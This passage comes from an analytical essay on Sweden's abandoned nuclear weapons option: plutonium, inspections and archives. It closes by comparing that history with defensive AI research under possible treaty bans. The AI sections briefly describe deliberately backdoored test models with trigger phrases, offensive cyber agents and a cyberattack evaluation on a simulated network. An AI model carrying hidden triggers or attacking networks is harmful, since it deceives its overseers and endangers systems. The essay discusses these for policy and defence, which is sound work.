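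Folkkampanjen complained that more than 200 pages of Forssberg's 1987 inquiry were still secret. The information behind the inquiry has been open since 1995, so the contents of those pages may now be available. The campaign also asked what had happened to the contaminated residue. According to the Radiation Safety Authority, FOA sent its remaining plutonium and contaminated material to Studsvik, though its survey does not trace the steel boxes. Later measurements at Ursvik found no radioactivity from FOA's work, but the independent survey that inspectors discussed there in 2008 never took place.

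Whatever the reason for them, the experiments added to Sweden's knowledge of the device but did nothing about its lack of weapons-grade plutonium.

### Plants and reactors

In 1971 AE closed its test reactor FR 0, which FOA had used to check weapon calculations. The Ågesta reactor ran until 1974 and closed because it was uneconomic. Until then Sweden could in principle have used Ågesta to make plutonium for a bomb, but the country still had no reprocessing plant. A government that reversed its policy in 1970 would therefore have waited about as long for a first bomb as one that decided to build it in 1965.

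The heavy water left the country as well. Sweden sent the 164 tonnes meant for Marviken to Canada in October 1970, five months after abandoning the reactor. Another 23 tonnes went to Canada in August 1974, and the United States received 25 tonnes. Marviken's heavy water had been under American inspection, so Sweden could not have used it for weapons without breaking an agreement. But a government that wanted to preserve the option would have had good reason to keep the rest.

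Plans for a Swedish reprocessing plant outlasted the weapons research. Folkkampanjen reports that residents near Sannäs overwhelmingly opposed the plant at a public meeting with AE in January 1970, and that the municipal council then threatened to veto it. A government working group nevertheless concluded in 1971 that the growing nuclear power industry would need a reprocessing plant by about 1990. In 1976 a public inquiry recommended that Sweden immediately start project studies for a plant that could process 800 tonnes of uranium a year.

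Britain later obtained 833 kilograms of plutonium from 140 tonnes of used Swedish reactor fuel. At that rate, the plant proposed in 1976, which Sweden never built, would have produced nearly five tonnes a year. The plutonium would have come from ordinary power reactors and would not have been weapons-grade, but Sweden would have owned the kind of plant that FOA's planners had always lacked. The plant would again have been a result of energy policy, proposed four years after FOA stopped its own experiments.

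### Plutonium

FOA delivered its last plutonium to AE on 20 December 1972, apart from two grams that it kept until 1986 and then gave to Uppsala University's physics department. FOA poured its remaining 7 kilograms of heavy water down the drain.

AE had much more plutonium than FOA. In 1969, the year after Sweden signed the NPT, AE borrowed 8 kilograms from Britain for experiments in FR 0. This was more than FOA thought one bomb required, so Sweden briefly had enough plutonium for a weapon, at least by weight. Jonter does not say what grade it was. To use it in a weapon, Sweden would have had to seize material that belonged to Britain, which would soon have asked for it back.

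Sweden also obtained a smaller amount of its own plutonium. In 1969 the European plant at Mol in Belgium reprocessed used fuel from Ågesta. Jonter's 2002 study records that AE imported 2.7 kilograms of plutonium that year, evidently from this fuel. The plutonium stayed in Sweden for more than forty years.

In March 2012, foreign minister Carl Bildt revealed that Sweden had secretly shipped plutonium to the United States, as The Local's *Sweden secretly shipped plutonium to US* (2012) reported. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Sweden to export plutonium to the United States* (2012) gives the amount as 3.3 kilograms and quotes the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority as saying that most of the plutonium was Swedish and came primarily from Ågesta fuel. The 2.7 kilograms imported in 1969 would account for about four-fifths of the total. The authority said the plutonium had been at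 Studsvik since the 1970s, under international safeguards.

American officials had begun planning the removal in 2009. *Plutonium Removal from Sweden*, a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, says that some of the plutonium was British and American and that it all came from former Swedish research and development. Sweden sent it on condition that the Americans destroy it. An official at the Radiation Safety Authority later admitted, in The Local's *We have no control over the plutonium* (2012), that Sweden could not check whether they had done so.

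By FOA's estimate, the 3.3 kilograms of plutonium was a little over half of what a bomb required. AE had obtained most of it through a civilian reprocessing contract and inspectors knew about it, so it was not a secret reserve. But Sweden still had separated plutonium 43 years after giving up freedom of action in 1968, which shows how long weapon material can remain after a country abandons the policy that made it relevant.

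Sweden's power industry owned far more plutonium abroad. In *Sweden wants to transfer ownership of 834 kg of separated plutonium to the United Kingdom*, Lowry and Swahn (2014) trace nearly all of it to a 1969 contract for reprocessing fuel from the Oskarshamn power station. The station's operator shipped the fuel to Sellafield between 1975 and 1982. In 2014 the Swedish government was preparing to let the operator transfer ownership of the plutonium to Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. By weight, there was enough for well over 100 bombs, more than the Swedish military had ever planned. But it was of little use to a Swedish weapons programme, because it was in Britain and came from an ordinary power reactor.

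### What the scientists did next

FOA's nuclear experts had begun advising Sweden's disarmament delegation in Geneva by 1965/66, while the officers were still asking for preparations for a bomb. This advisory work became a large part of their job after 1972. FOA's research programme for 1972/73 listed environmental questions and technical support for disarmament negotiations among its new aims, alongside protection. FOA's experts later helped draft a treaty that Sweden presented in Geneva in June 1983, which Jonter describes as a complete ban on nuclear weapons. In the 1990s FOA worked with the United States to install a station in eastern Russia that monitors radioactivity in the air.

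The environmental work grew out of FOA's earlier research on fallout. Bertilsson follows that research into the 1970s, when Swedes were arguing about nuclear power, and shows that FOA had come to study how to protect animals and plants as well as people.

Some later research still required knowledge of weapons. FOA studied how plutonium devices change in storage and how to protect equipment against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. In the 1980s and 1990s it also collected technical information on the spread of nuclear weapons. An expert judging whether another state is building a bomb needs to know what the work looks like, so disarmament work kept some of FOA's expertise in use. But it gave nobody practice in casting plutonium or shaping explosive charges, and FOA had closed the laboratory used for casting.

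Most of the people who did this work had probably retired by the 1990s. A scientist who was 30 when parliament approved protection research in 1958 would have turned 65 in 1993. The conference lectures of 1972 and FOA's secret reports could preserve the results for longer, but a new team would have had to relearn the practical skills.

### A moratorium or an end

According to the Stimson Center's introduction to Cole's 1996 study, Cole regards Sweden's 1972 decision as "more of a moratorium than an eternal ban" and thinks that Sweden kept the capability to build nuclear weapons. It is unclear which decision this means. The introduction says that Sweden signed the NPT in 1972, but Sweden signed it in 1968. In 1972, FOA closed a laboratory.

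Cole has a reasonable point about politics. The 1968 bill stated that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, but a later government could revise that judgement, and a state can withdraw from the NPT. Cole also distinguishes being able to build a bomb from wanting to, and asks what circumstances might change Sweden's decision. A country with a nuclear power industry, uranium and good engineers never loses the ability altogether. By Meyer's standard, Sweden would almost certainly still have had latent capability.

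By the end of 1974, Sweden had closed Ågesta, taken apart the Ursvik laboratory and sent most of its heavy water abroad. It could not have resumed where it stopped, so "moratorium" is misleading in practical terms. To start again, Sweden would have had to build a reprocessing plant and probably a reactor, find new staff for the metal work, and either replace its imported fuel or break its promises about it. That would have taken at least the five and a half years the military expected in 1965.

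Sweden is further from a bomb now than it was when Cole wrote. In a 2016 update, the International Panel on Fissile Materials cited the NNSA as saying that no plutonium remained in the country. The NNSA presumably meant separated plutonium, since used reactor fuel always contains some. FOA became part of the Swedish Defence Research Agency in 2001 and left Ursvik in 2005. When Swedish and international inspectors visited the old plutonium laboratory in 2008, they found little except office equipment.

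## What parliament, the United States and inspectors could see

American inspectors visited FOA's site at Ursvik between 1964 and 1966, when its plutonium laboratory was in use. They were there to count nuclear material and had no right to ask what the research was for. Inspectors who visited in 2008 found little except office equipment. Parliament approved FOA's funding every year, and as early as 1954 the head of FOA's physics department had talked to an American diplomat about ways of getting the bomb. Sweden never completely hid its nuclear weapons option, but few people outside a small circle could see its full extent.

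### What parliament knew

Members of parliament must have known that FOA did nuclear research. The appropriations committee, Statsutskottet (1959), covered FOA's request for 23.6 million kronor for 1959/60 and members' motions on nuclear weapons in the same report. In the next year's budget bill, the government told parliament that FOA had asked for money to collect design information and that Defence Minister Andersson had refused it.

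The 1959 grant was headed "certain research activities," which revealed much less. Nobody could have guessed from that heading that FOA would order new studies of weapons-grade plutonium that September.

To learn that, a member needed access to secret papers. Forssberg's reply to Larsson was that the standing committee on defence had it.

The committee's access to the files is a good argument against deliberate deception, because ministers who meant to deceive parliament would be unlikely to have left the files open to some of its members. It is weaker evidence that parliament knew what FOA was doing. A committee member had to know that the plutonium studies existed before asking for them, and could not have described them in open debate afterwards. It is unclear which papers the committee read. So even if nobody lied to them, most members of parliament voted on the protection mandate without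 being able to check what FOA did under it.

Larsson's charge fits the years before 1954 better. Jonter (1999) writes in *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* (Sweden, the USA and nuclear energy) that officials then claimed FOA did only protection research. That claim was untrue, because in 1948 FOA had reported on how to make a bomb, and in 1953 Sigvard Eklund wrote the military's secret plan for one. After 1958 the label had parliament's approval and its meaning was disputed, so it is harder to call its use a lie.

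### What the Americans learned

The United States was interested in Swedish uranium before the Swedish foreign ministry clearly understood what uranium was. On 27 July 1945, ten days before the bombing of Hiroshima, the American ambassador, Hershel Johnson, asked for an option on all the uranium Sweden might produce. He had flown to London for his instructions because Washington feared that someone might decipher a telegram. Sweden refused the option but promised to control its uranium exports.

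In the spring of 1948, the US Atomic Energy Commission froze nuclear exports to Sweden because it thought it knew too little about Swedish plans. In October the State Department decided to post a science attaché to Stockholm, and by the end of the month the embassy had worked out how Swedish nuclear work was organised. Its information was good. In 1950 an embassy adviser predicted that Sweden's first reactor would probably be running in January 1954, and it started that July.

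Swedish officials also volunteered a lot of information to the Americans. In November 1954 Torsten Magnusson, FOA's head of physics, told his old friend Howard Robinson of the American embassy in Paris that Sweden did not yet have the research capacity to make nuclear weapons. To get them, it could divert resources from other industries at great cost, make a secret agreement for Western help, or buy a few bombs from the West. Several Swedish decision-makers told Robinson that buying was probably best.

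Malte Jacobsson, chairman of the government's Atomic Committee, followed this up by asking the head of the Atomic Energy Commission whether the United States would sell Sweden a small number of bombs, perhaps 25. In June 1957 the Swedish ambassador, Erik Boheman, also asked about missiles that could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, hoping the Americans would supply the nuclear warheads if Sweden needed them. American officials replied that the law allowed such help only for countries with a mutual defence arrangement with the United States. Sweden could not make such an arrangement and stay non-aligned.

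In *Making a Historical Survey of a State's Nuclear Ambitions*, Jonter (2003) says that American files contain exhaustive reports on these approaches, while the Swedish archives open to him had hardly anything. He guesses that officials in a non-aligned country were careful about what they put on paper. The idea itself was public, since Jacobsson had argued in the journal *Tiden* for buying bombs and storing them abroad. But American diplomats knew that Swedish officials were actually asking about it, and most members of parliament probably did not.

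The State Department's analysts made fairly accurate technical estimates. In December 1958 they noted that the Swedes expected to be able to start production in 1963 or 1964, but the analysts thought Sweden would not have enough plutonium before 1965, mainly because it had cut back its civilian programme. FOA's secret plan of July 1958 also expected the first 10 kilograms in 1965. The analysts may have heard the date from a Swede or worked it out from the reactor programme, but either way they understood the main obstacle about as well as FOA did.

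The analysts were worse at judging Swedish politics. In February 1960 they thought opposition to the nuclear plans was too weak to stop or even delay them, although it had already helped to put off the decision twice. They expected Sweden to keep trying to buy weapons, or at least materials and know-how, because making its own would cost too much. Andersson had just promised parliament broader protection research, but the report was titled "Swedish Government initiates nuclear weapons research," so the analysts evidently did not simply accept the Swedish label.

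On 6 April 1960 the US National Security Council decided not to supply Sweden with nuclear warheads and to discourage it from making its own, as Jonter found from the council's declassified paper. The council saw one advantage in a Swedish bomb, that it might persuade Norway and Denmark to accept nuclear weapons on their territory, but did not think this was reason enough to support one. It preferred Sweden to spend its limited money on early warning, air control and modern weapons without nuclear warheads, which the United States was willing to sell. It also believed that Sweden could not make a bomb without foreign design help and Western equipment, so refusing to provide these would be an effective way to discourage it.

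The same paper said that if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States should be prepared to help as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Swedish officers had wanted the bomb partly because Sweden had no such protection. But this was internal American policy, not a promise to Sweden.

In Arms Control Wonk's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (part 2)* (2009), Andreas Persbo goes further and refers to a deal between the two governments. He reports Wilhelm Agrell's observation that Sweden lengthened several runways in the late 1960s enough to take strategic bombers, which its own air force did not have. Persbo admits that few primary sources exist. The council's paper recommended discreet liaison with the Swedish armed forces, which makes close military contacts plausible, but it does not show that Sweden gave up the bomb in return for protection.

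Persbo also writes that until 1964 American intelligence thought Sweden was on its way to a nuclear weapon, but became considerably more cautious afterwards. He suggests that the Americans knew Sweden was no longer seeking one, but he does not name the intelligence estimates. If so, the analysts reached that conclusion before the Swedish government refused the military's preparations in 1966.

They could have reached that conclusion from other evidence. In 1964 AE ordered enriched uranium for Marviken, which made the reactor much less useful for weapons. The analysts had also noted in 1958 Prime Minister Erlander's public statement that Sweden would not go ahead with nuclear weapons if the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests. The three countries signed a partial ban in August 1963.

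Glenn Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission met Jan Rydberg in January 1963 and asked him directly whether Sweden planned to make nuclear weapons. Rydberg said that Sweden had no weapons programme but that protection research would be useful for one. Forssberg's inquiry acknowledged this as a secondary motive for the research 24 years later. But Seaborg had only one scientist's word, and his inspectors could not have confirmed it.

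### What the inspectors counted

Sweden had accepted inspection as a condition of American help. Under the agreement of January 1956 and its later amendments, American officials could examine the design of reactors that used American material, study their operating data and check the accounts of the material they held. The first inspection took place at Studsvik on 24 and 25 May 1960, after the American-supported research reactor R2 came into use. The two sides agreed that AE would report quarterly on the location and use of the American uranium.

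In the early years, the inspectors mainly discussed these reports and checked R2's fuel elements. From 1964 they also counted plutonium and neutron sources, which took them to Ursvik. Jonter lists nine inspections from May 1960 to March 1966, lasting 25 days in all. The inspections were friendly, and AE largely designed the routines itself. The main dispute was about mixed fuel. If AE combined equal amounts of Swedish and American uranium, the Americans wanted to control the whole batch, while the Swedes thought American control should cover only half.

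The inspectors' rights followed American material and left a good deal out.

| Item | Did American inspection cover it? |
|---|---|
| Enriched uranium in R2 | Yes, from 1960 |
| American plutonium | Yes, with physical counts from 1964 |
| American heavy water for Marviken | Yes |
| 26 tonnes of American heavy water bought in 1957 | No, because a separate contract without inspection rights covered it |
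| Norwegian heavy water | No |
| British plutonium that FOA used | No, because it was not American |
| Calculations, explosives tests and staff | No |

The American inspectors visited the laboratory but had no rights over the British plutonium, which left a large gap in their oversight. According to the register Jonter compiled, AE imported 200 grams from Britain in August 1964 and 404 grams in October 1966, evidently for FOA's research. Together these deliveries account for the roughly 600 grams that FOA had. The larger one came seven months after the Americans' last recorded inspection of 1966.

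The inspectors also had no right to see what AE was writing. When they came to Studsvik in May 1960, AE was less than four weeks from completing its report for FOA on a Swedish plutonium factory. The report consisted of an engineer's estimates, and preparing it used no American uranium.

Work on the weapon itself was even harder for outsiders to observe. Arms Control Wonk describes about a hundred scientists and engineers working on it at the end of the 1950s at Grindsjön, a remote FOA site south of Stockholm. They studied how explosives could compress plutonium, ran calculations on an IBM computer installed in 1961, and tested their results with substitute metals. Even an inspector free to question them might have learned little, because some of them later said they had never been instructed to build a weapon.

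It was also hard to tell from a reactor what its owners wanted. Even a complete set of drawings would not have shown an inspector why Marviken was designed to refuel while running. Peter Margen, who managed AE's reactor projects, recalled that his team wanted this feature purely for economic reasons. They mentioned its possible military value in discussions with AE's management, but nobody ever instructed the designers to pursue it.

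Trying to avoid inspection did not prove a weapons plan either. In February 1959 AE had a paper on how Ågesta might be kept free of inspection, which looks suspicious given the military's interest in that reactor. But in October 1957 the state power company Vattenfall had also called inspection troublesome. It suggested keeping American material at only a few plants, which would have limited what the inspectors saw.

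American conditions still made it harder for Sweden to build a bomb. Persbo reports that the military looked at Ågesta again when Marviken ran into difficulties in 1966 and 1967, and that there were preliminary plans to replace the reactor's American heavy water with Norwegian heavy water. He cites no document for this, and he attributes the problem with the American water to American inspection. But if that water was part of the 1957 purchase, inspectors had no right to inspect it, and the obstacle was Sweden's promise not to use American material for weapons.

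In practice, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took over the American inspections in 1972, the year FOA stopped its plutonium experiments. From 1975 it could check all nuclear material in Sweden, whatever its origin. These checks would have covered the British plutonium, but not calculations or explosives tests with substitute metals.

### Recovering the purpose from the files

In 1991 United Nations inspectors discovered that Iraq had been preparing to make nuclear weapons despite having joined the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, under which states give inspectors more information and wider access. States must describe their present and planned nuclear work, including research on enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, but not past work.

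Sweden signed the protocol in 1998, and the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate went further by commissioning Jonter's histories to attach to Sweden's declaration to the IAEA, which accepted the project as a support task in 2000. One hope was that a history would help inspectors when a plant's accounts did not balance, because the explanation might date from before international inspection began.

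Jonter worked alone and part-time for almost four years. He began with the American archives because they offered a general picture that he could not find in Sweden. There he found organisation charts, the names of key people and the dates of important meetings, which he could then follow up in Swedish files. He listed the relevant laws, agreements, inspections and laboratories, and compiled registers of plutonium and heavy water.

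Jonter also interviewed former employees of FOA and AE, especially where documents on the two organisations' co-operation were sparse. Most were sceptical at first. He thought that some were still loyal to their old employers or afraid that journalists would distort their words, and that others might feel guilty. He also warns that a witness may want revenge on a former colleague.

The most revealing papers showed who wanted a piece of work and why. A technical report on weapons-grade plutonium could have several uses, but FOA's letter of April 1961 shows who ordered such a report and when, and the cost studies suggest an interest in production. The directives show what the government allowed at the time. Without the directives, a historian could tell that FOA was interested in production but not whether it was breaking a rule.

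The registers show that FOA never had enough plutonium for a bomb, but they reveal little about anyone's intentions. They also need to be checked against other papers. For example, the 1969 register records permission to transport 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, although AE imported only 2.7 kilograms.

This evidence took a long time to assemble. Jonter's study of the co-operation between FOA and AE appeared in 2002, 44 years after parliament approved protection research and 30 years after FOA ended its plutonium experiments. By then a journalist had brought the subject to public attention, the government had held an inquiry and released its background papers, and a former FOA scientist had helped to get more documents declassified. The United States had also released its own record of what Swedish officials said.

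Sweden also had no weapons option left to protect. A government that still wanted to keep one would have had good reason to withhold the letters and cost studies, because they show its purpose most clearly.

In its preface to Jonter's 2001 study, the inspectorate claimed rather too much when it wrote that the research allowed it to show that Sweden's ambitions to produce nuclear weapons were over. Old files can show what FOA did and how it closed its laboratories, but they cannot rule out later work that they don't record, so the IAEA still needed its inspectors to check for it.

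Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed to make shorter surveys on the Swedish model, each with three experts and about ten months to write some 30 pages. The Soviet Union had run most of the nuclear work on their territory and entrusted it to Russians. Jonter expected most of the essential documents to be in Russia, so the three countries would depend on Russia's willingness to open its archives.

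## The case for and against an AI parallel

Writers on AI policy often borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, covers a "Chips for Peace" plan modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" and a form of deterrence in which rival states could attack each other's AI infrastructure. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA, finds some value in such parallels but notes that other experts consider them a distraction. Nobody seems to have compared defensive AI research with Swedish protection research, or with nuclear hedging, so the comparison has to be worked out from the Swedish case.

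A state that accepted a ban on some AI capability might keep the people, knowledge and equipment for it in use through defensive research. Sweden did something like this for weapon physics under FOA's mandate, though not for plutonium. Whether this could work for AI depends on what the ban covers.

### Three possible bans

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An international body would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, while smaller ones would need no permission. By the draft's figures, training the existing Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum.

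A compute cap is easier to check than the 1958 bill's rule against research "aimed directly" at design, because it depends on a measurement rather than on anyone's purpose. But it would not stop AI from improving, since developers could still make progress through better training data and algorithms (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

A ban on offensive cyber systems would forbid building AI that breaks into other people's computers. The nearest precedent may be the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinates export controls. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the arrangement added "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013. That rule covers only exports, so a state can still develop such software at home. A ban on development would have to distinguish between purposes, because a program that finds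 a weakness in a hospital's network is as useful to an attacker as to the hospital.

The last case is a ban on research towards AI that automates AI research. Supporters fear that such systems would build better ones too quickly for people to keep up. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below some threshold on tests of AI research. He concedes that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would not prove that the model lacks the ability. The ban could also come too late to keep the capability latent, because the leading companies are already trying to automate their own research.

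No such treaty is in force. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt their draft.

The United States and China have started talks on AI, but with more modest aims. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to continue discussing advanced AI and set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive AI governance. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and promised more co-operation on AI but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip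 row*. They also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But at the same gathering Trump said the United States opposed anything that could control or restrain superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

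### What defensive AI research covers

Red-teaming is probably the best-known kind. Specialists inside or outside a company try to make its new model produce harmful output before release, and the company publishes a summary of their findings. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that these exercises end as soon as the harmful output appears. They rarely establish whether someone could have used it, or whether an ordinary web search would have been just as useful.

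Dangerous-capability testing measures what a model could do if someone misused it or if it behaved badly on its own. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, describes a pilot programme that tested models for persuasion and deception, offensive hacking, self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves) and reasoning about themselves. According to the survey, the most mature test looks for knowledge useful in developing weapons. Its designers removed sensitive material from it before publishing.

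Some researchers deliberately build flawed models. They might train a small model to behave well until it sees a particular phrase, then check whether their inspection methods reveal the fault. Because they put the fault there, they know what the inspection should find.

Other defenders use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers can exploit them. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking ability. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) report that Europe then lost this access.

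Defensive work also includes protecting model weights, because a thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the owner's safeguards. Scher doubts that the companies' security could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

### The case for the parallel

Defensive cyber research may require building an AI that can attack. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes a defensive project that uses a "Red Agent," an AI system that invents new attacks on critical systems inside a simulation. The project's developers warn that the agent could become a powerful weapon if malicious people obtained it. They want to confine it to simulations with no connection to working networks and to treat every attack it finds as sensitive.

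These precautions could prevent an accident or a theft, but the owner would still have the weapon. FOA's research on blast was safer in this respect because it could use ordinary explosives in place of a nuclear weapon. A cyber defender has no such substitute, because an attack that works in a faithful simulation will probably work on the real system. Under a ban on offensive cyber systems, defensive research could therefore preserve more of the banned capability than FOA's research did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offence.

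The same tools are often useful to both attackers and defenders. *Incalmo* (2025) presents a system that uses a language model to attack computer networks so that their owners can find security gaps. Its developers acknowledge that real attackers could use it too. They went ahead because they judged that the benefits outweighed the harm and that such technologies have in many cases helped defenders more than attackers. Even if defenders do gain more, a state that wanted to keep an offensive option would still have one.

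Defensive and frontier AI research also draw on overlapping groups of experts. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. He guesses that criminalising such research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Most of these people would need other work, and testing and securing existing models would suit many of them. The S-programme similarly kept Sweden's small pool of nuclear specialists employed.

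Enforcing a ban could keep some of the skills alive. To check that a model is too weak to do AI research, examiners would have to get its best performance out of it, which Scher expects to include fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Developers do much the same to improve a model. Examiners would therefore need a fair amount of a developer's skill, whereas the American inspectors who visited Ursvik in the 1960s could count plutonium without knowing how to cast it.

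Politicians can also support defensive research without giving up much. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Little more than a week later, Trump ruled out any global restraint on the technology. Testing is thus acceptable to a government that opposes limits, and people who want limits usually want more testing too. The Swedish government needed a policy that both sides could similarly accept in 1958, when its own party was split over the bomb.

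A treaty could make the defensive label even more useful. Finke counts both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI as "preparedness," and considers progress in preparedness as a possible condition for raising a compute cap. A government eager to resume training would then have a respectable reason to fund as much safety research as it could. Finke also warns that developers who expected a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend the time preparing to build faster afterwards. That would resemble Swedish freedom of action, except that developers would be waiting for an expiry date instead of a postponed vote.

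Most of FOA's research really was about protection, but it still helped to preserve the option of a bomb. AI safety research could preserve a similar option even if the researchers' motives are honest.

### The case against the parallel

Sweden's knowledge did not get it a bomb, because it never had the plutonium. A state without enough chips would be in a similar position under a compute cap. Its red-teamers might understand foreign models very well and still be unable to train one. The United States is already trying to keep China short of chips. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced chips on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

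This objection is strong for most countries but weak for the United States, which already has many chips, and probably for China. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let monitored data centres keep running existing models. They accept that this shortens the breakout time, the time between deciding to build superintelligence and succeeding. They think a country might need a decade or more just to rebuild the infrastructure if states dismantled their chips and chip factories instead.

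New data centres can also be built quickly. Finke puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre at around four months and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one at 12 months, whereas AE had expected a Swedish plutonium factory to take more than three years. The countries that lead in AI would therefore keep most of their option by having chips, whether or not they did any defensive research. That weakens the parallel with Sweden, but it does little to ease concerns about a sudden breakout.

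The Swedish option also lapsed because the energy industry came to want reactors that were unsuitable for weapons. Something similar could happen to data centres. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could confine chips to permitted work. If companies could no longer train large models, they might also choose to stop paying for fast connections. But replacing cables would presumably be much quicker than replacing a reactor.

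A second objection is that much defensive work examines existing models without making them more capable. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests whether language models help with legitimate security work and refuse to help with attacks. It scores each response by how much the response would reduce the effort still needed for misuse. The paper says that it does not aim to discover unknown software flaws or improve offensive operations. Such work resembles FOA's measurements of fallout more than its plutonium studies, although the paper concedes that attackers could use the benchmark for practice.

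The strength of this objection depends on what is banned. Under a compute cap it is fairly convincing, because learning how to make a model misbehave does not teach a tester how to run a very large training job. Engineers who stopped running those jobs would slowly lose the practical skill, as FOA's metallurgists did after their laboratory closed. The objection is much less convincing under a cyber ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people across industry and government think Anthropic's Mythos model has the abilities of an unprecedented cyberweapon. A laboratory that kept such a model only to study it would have the banned capability without extending its research. The same would be true of a model that could already automate AI research.

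No one seems to need a cover today, either. The Swedish government had to call its research "protection" because parliament had rejected the alternative. No parliament has refused American companies permission to build stronger models, and Trump boasted in Shenzhen that his country leads the world in superintelligence. Anthropic didn't disguise its hacking model when it offered it to European defenders. Even under the draft treaty, states could openly keep using models they had already trained. Today's red-teaming is therefore poor evidence that anyone is hedging.

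But this objection applies mainly to the present, when there is no ban to evade. The Swedish policy was also less secret than the objection implies. Freedom of action was a public policy, though the government kept most people from knowing how far the studies had gone. A state could hedge with AI in the same way, by openly funding defence and saying little about the details.

An AI treaty would differ from the 1958 mandate in who interprets it. The Swedish limit was domestic, so Swedish ministers could decide what counted as protection, and no foreign government had standing to object. Under a treaty, each side would judge its rival's laboratories. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. They would probably be just as suspicious of a large American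 programme of defensive research. That suspicion could make it harder to pass off other research as defensive, but could also lead governments to accuse each other over honest work.

### Comparing the ingredients

The two cases are easier to compare one ingredient at a time.

| Ingredient | Sweden | AI | Where the mapping fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | FOA's physicists, chemists and metallurgists | Researchers who test, attack and secure models | AI may take over much of the research |
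| Knowledge | Physics of the chain reaction, critical mass, metal casting | Methods of attack, testing and training | Testing a large model does not teach someone to train one |
| Facilities | The Ursvik laboratory, reactors, a reprocessing plant that Sweden never built | Data centres and isolated test systems | The large data centres already exist and have paying customers |
| Materials | Weapons-grade plutonium and inspection-free heavy water | AI chips | The leading states have plenty of chips, but chips become outdated within years |
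| Finished product | None | Weights of models that exceed a new limit | Sweden had no bomb to keep or give up |

Chips are much easier than plutonium for a rich state to accumulate, but they don't last as long. Sweden owned too little plutonium for a weapon, but what it had lasted for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips work for only a few years, so a state that wanted to preserve an option through its chips would have to keep buying new ones. Tracking sales under a treaty could reveal those purchases.

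The parallel between Sweden's nuclear scientists and today's AI researchers is fairly good but may not last. Sweden's nuclear capability declined as its scientists aged, and the protection programme helped mainly by keeping them in practice. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. Once AI systems can do the research, a state will need only computing power to continue it, because it can copy the systems as often as it likes. It would then have little reason to run a defensive programme just to keep its experts employed.

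Model weights have no good Swedish equivalent. They are closest to a finished bomb in storage, except that the owner can easily copy them and use them repeatedly. Guarding them is defensive, since a thief could otherwise run the model. But a state that guarded the weights of a banned system would keep the capability even if it did no research. FOA could not have kept a weapons capability that way with its reports and half a kilogram of plutonium.

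A state that only borrows a model is much worse off. Swedish planners had rejected imported nuclear weapons to avoid depending on a supplier, but European defenders depended on one for Mythos 5. Using the model may have taught them something about attack and defence, but once they lost access they had no copy to study or use.

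## Whether defensive AI research yields the restricted capability

FOA's scientists could study nuclear weapons for years without having one, but researchers who test an AI model for dangerous abilities usually need the model itself. A defensive AI programme may therefore already hold what a treaty would ban. This overlap is clearest for offensive cyber systems. Under a ban on AI that automates AI research, whether the programme holds the banned capability depends on whether the same system can do both safety research and capability research. Under a compute cap, it depends mostly on which models the state trained before the cap and kept.

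### Attacks on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" for these models to attack. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model took over the network, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded the Mythos 5 that European defenders used, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

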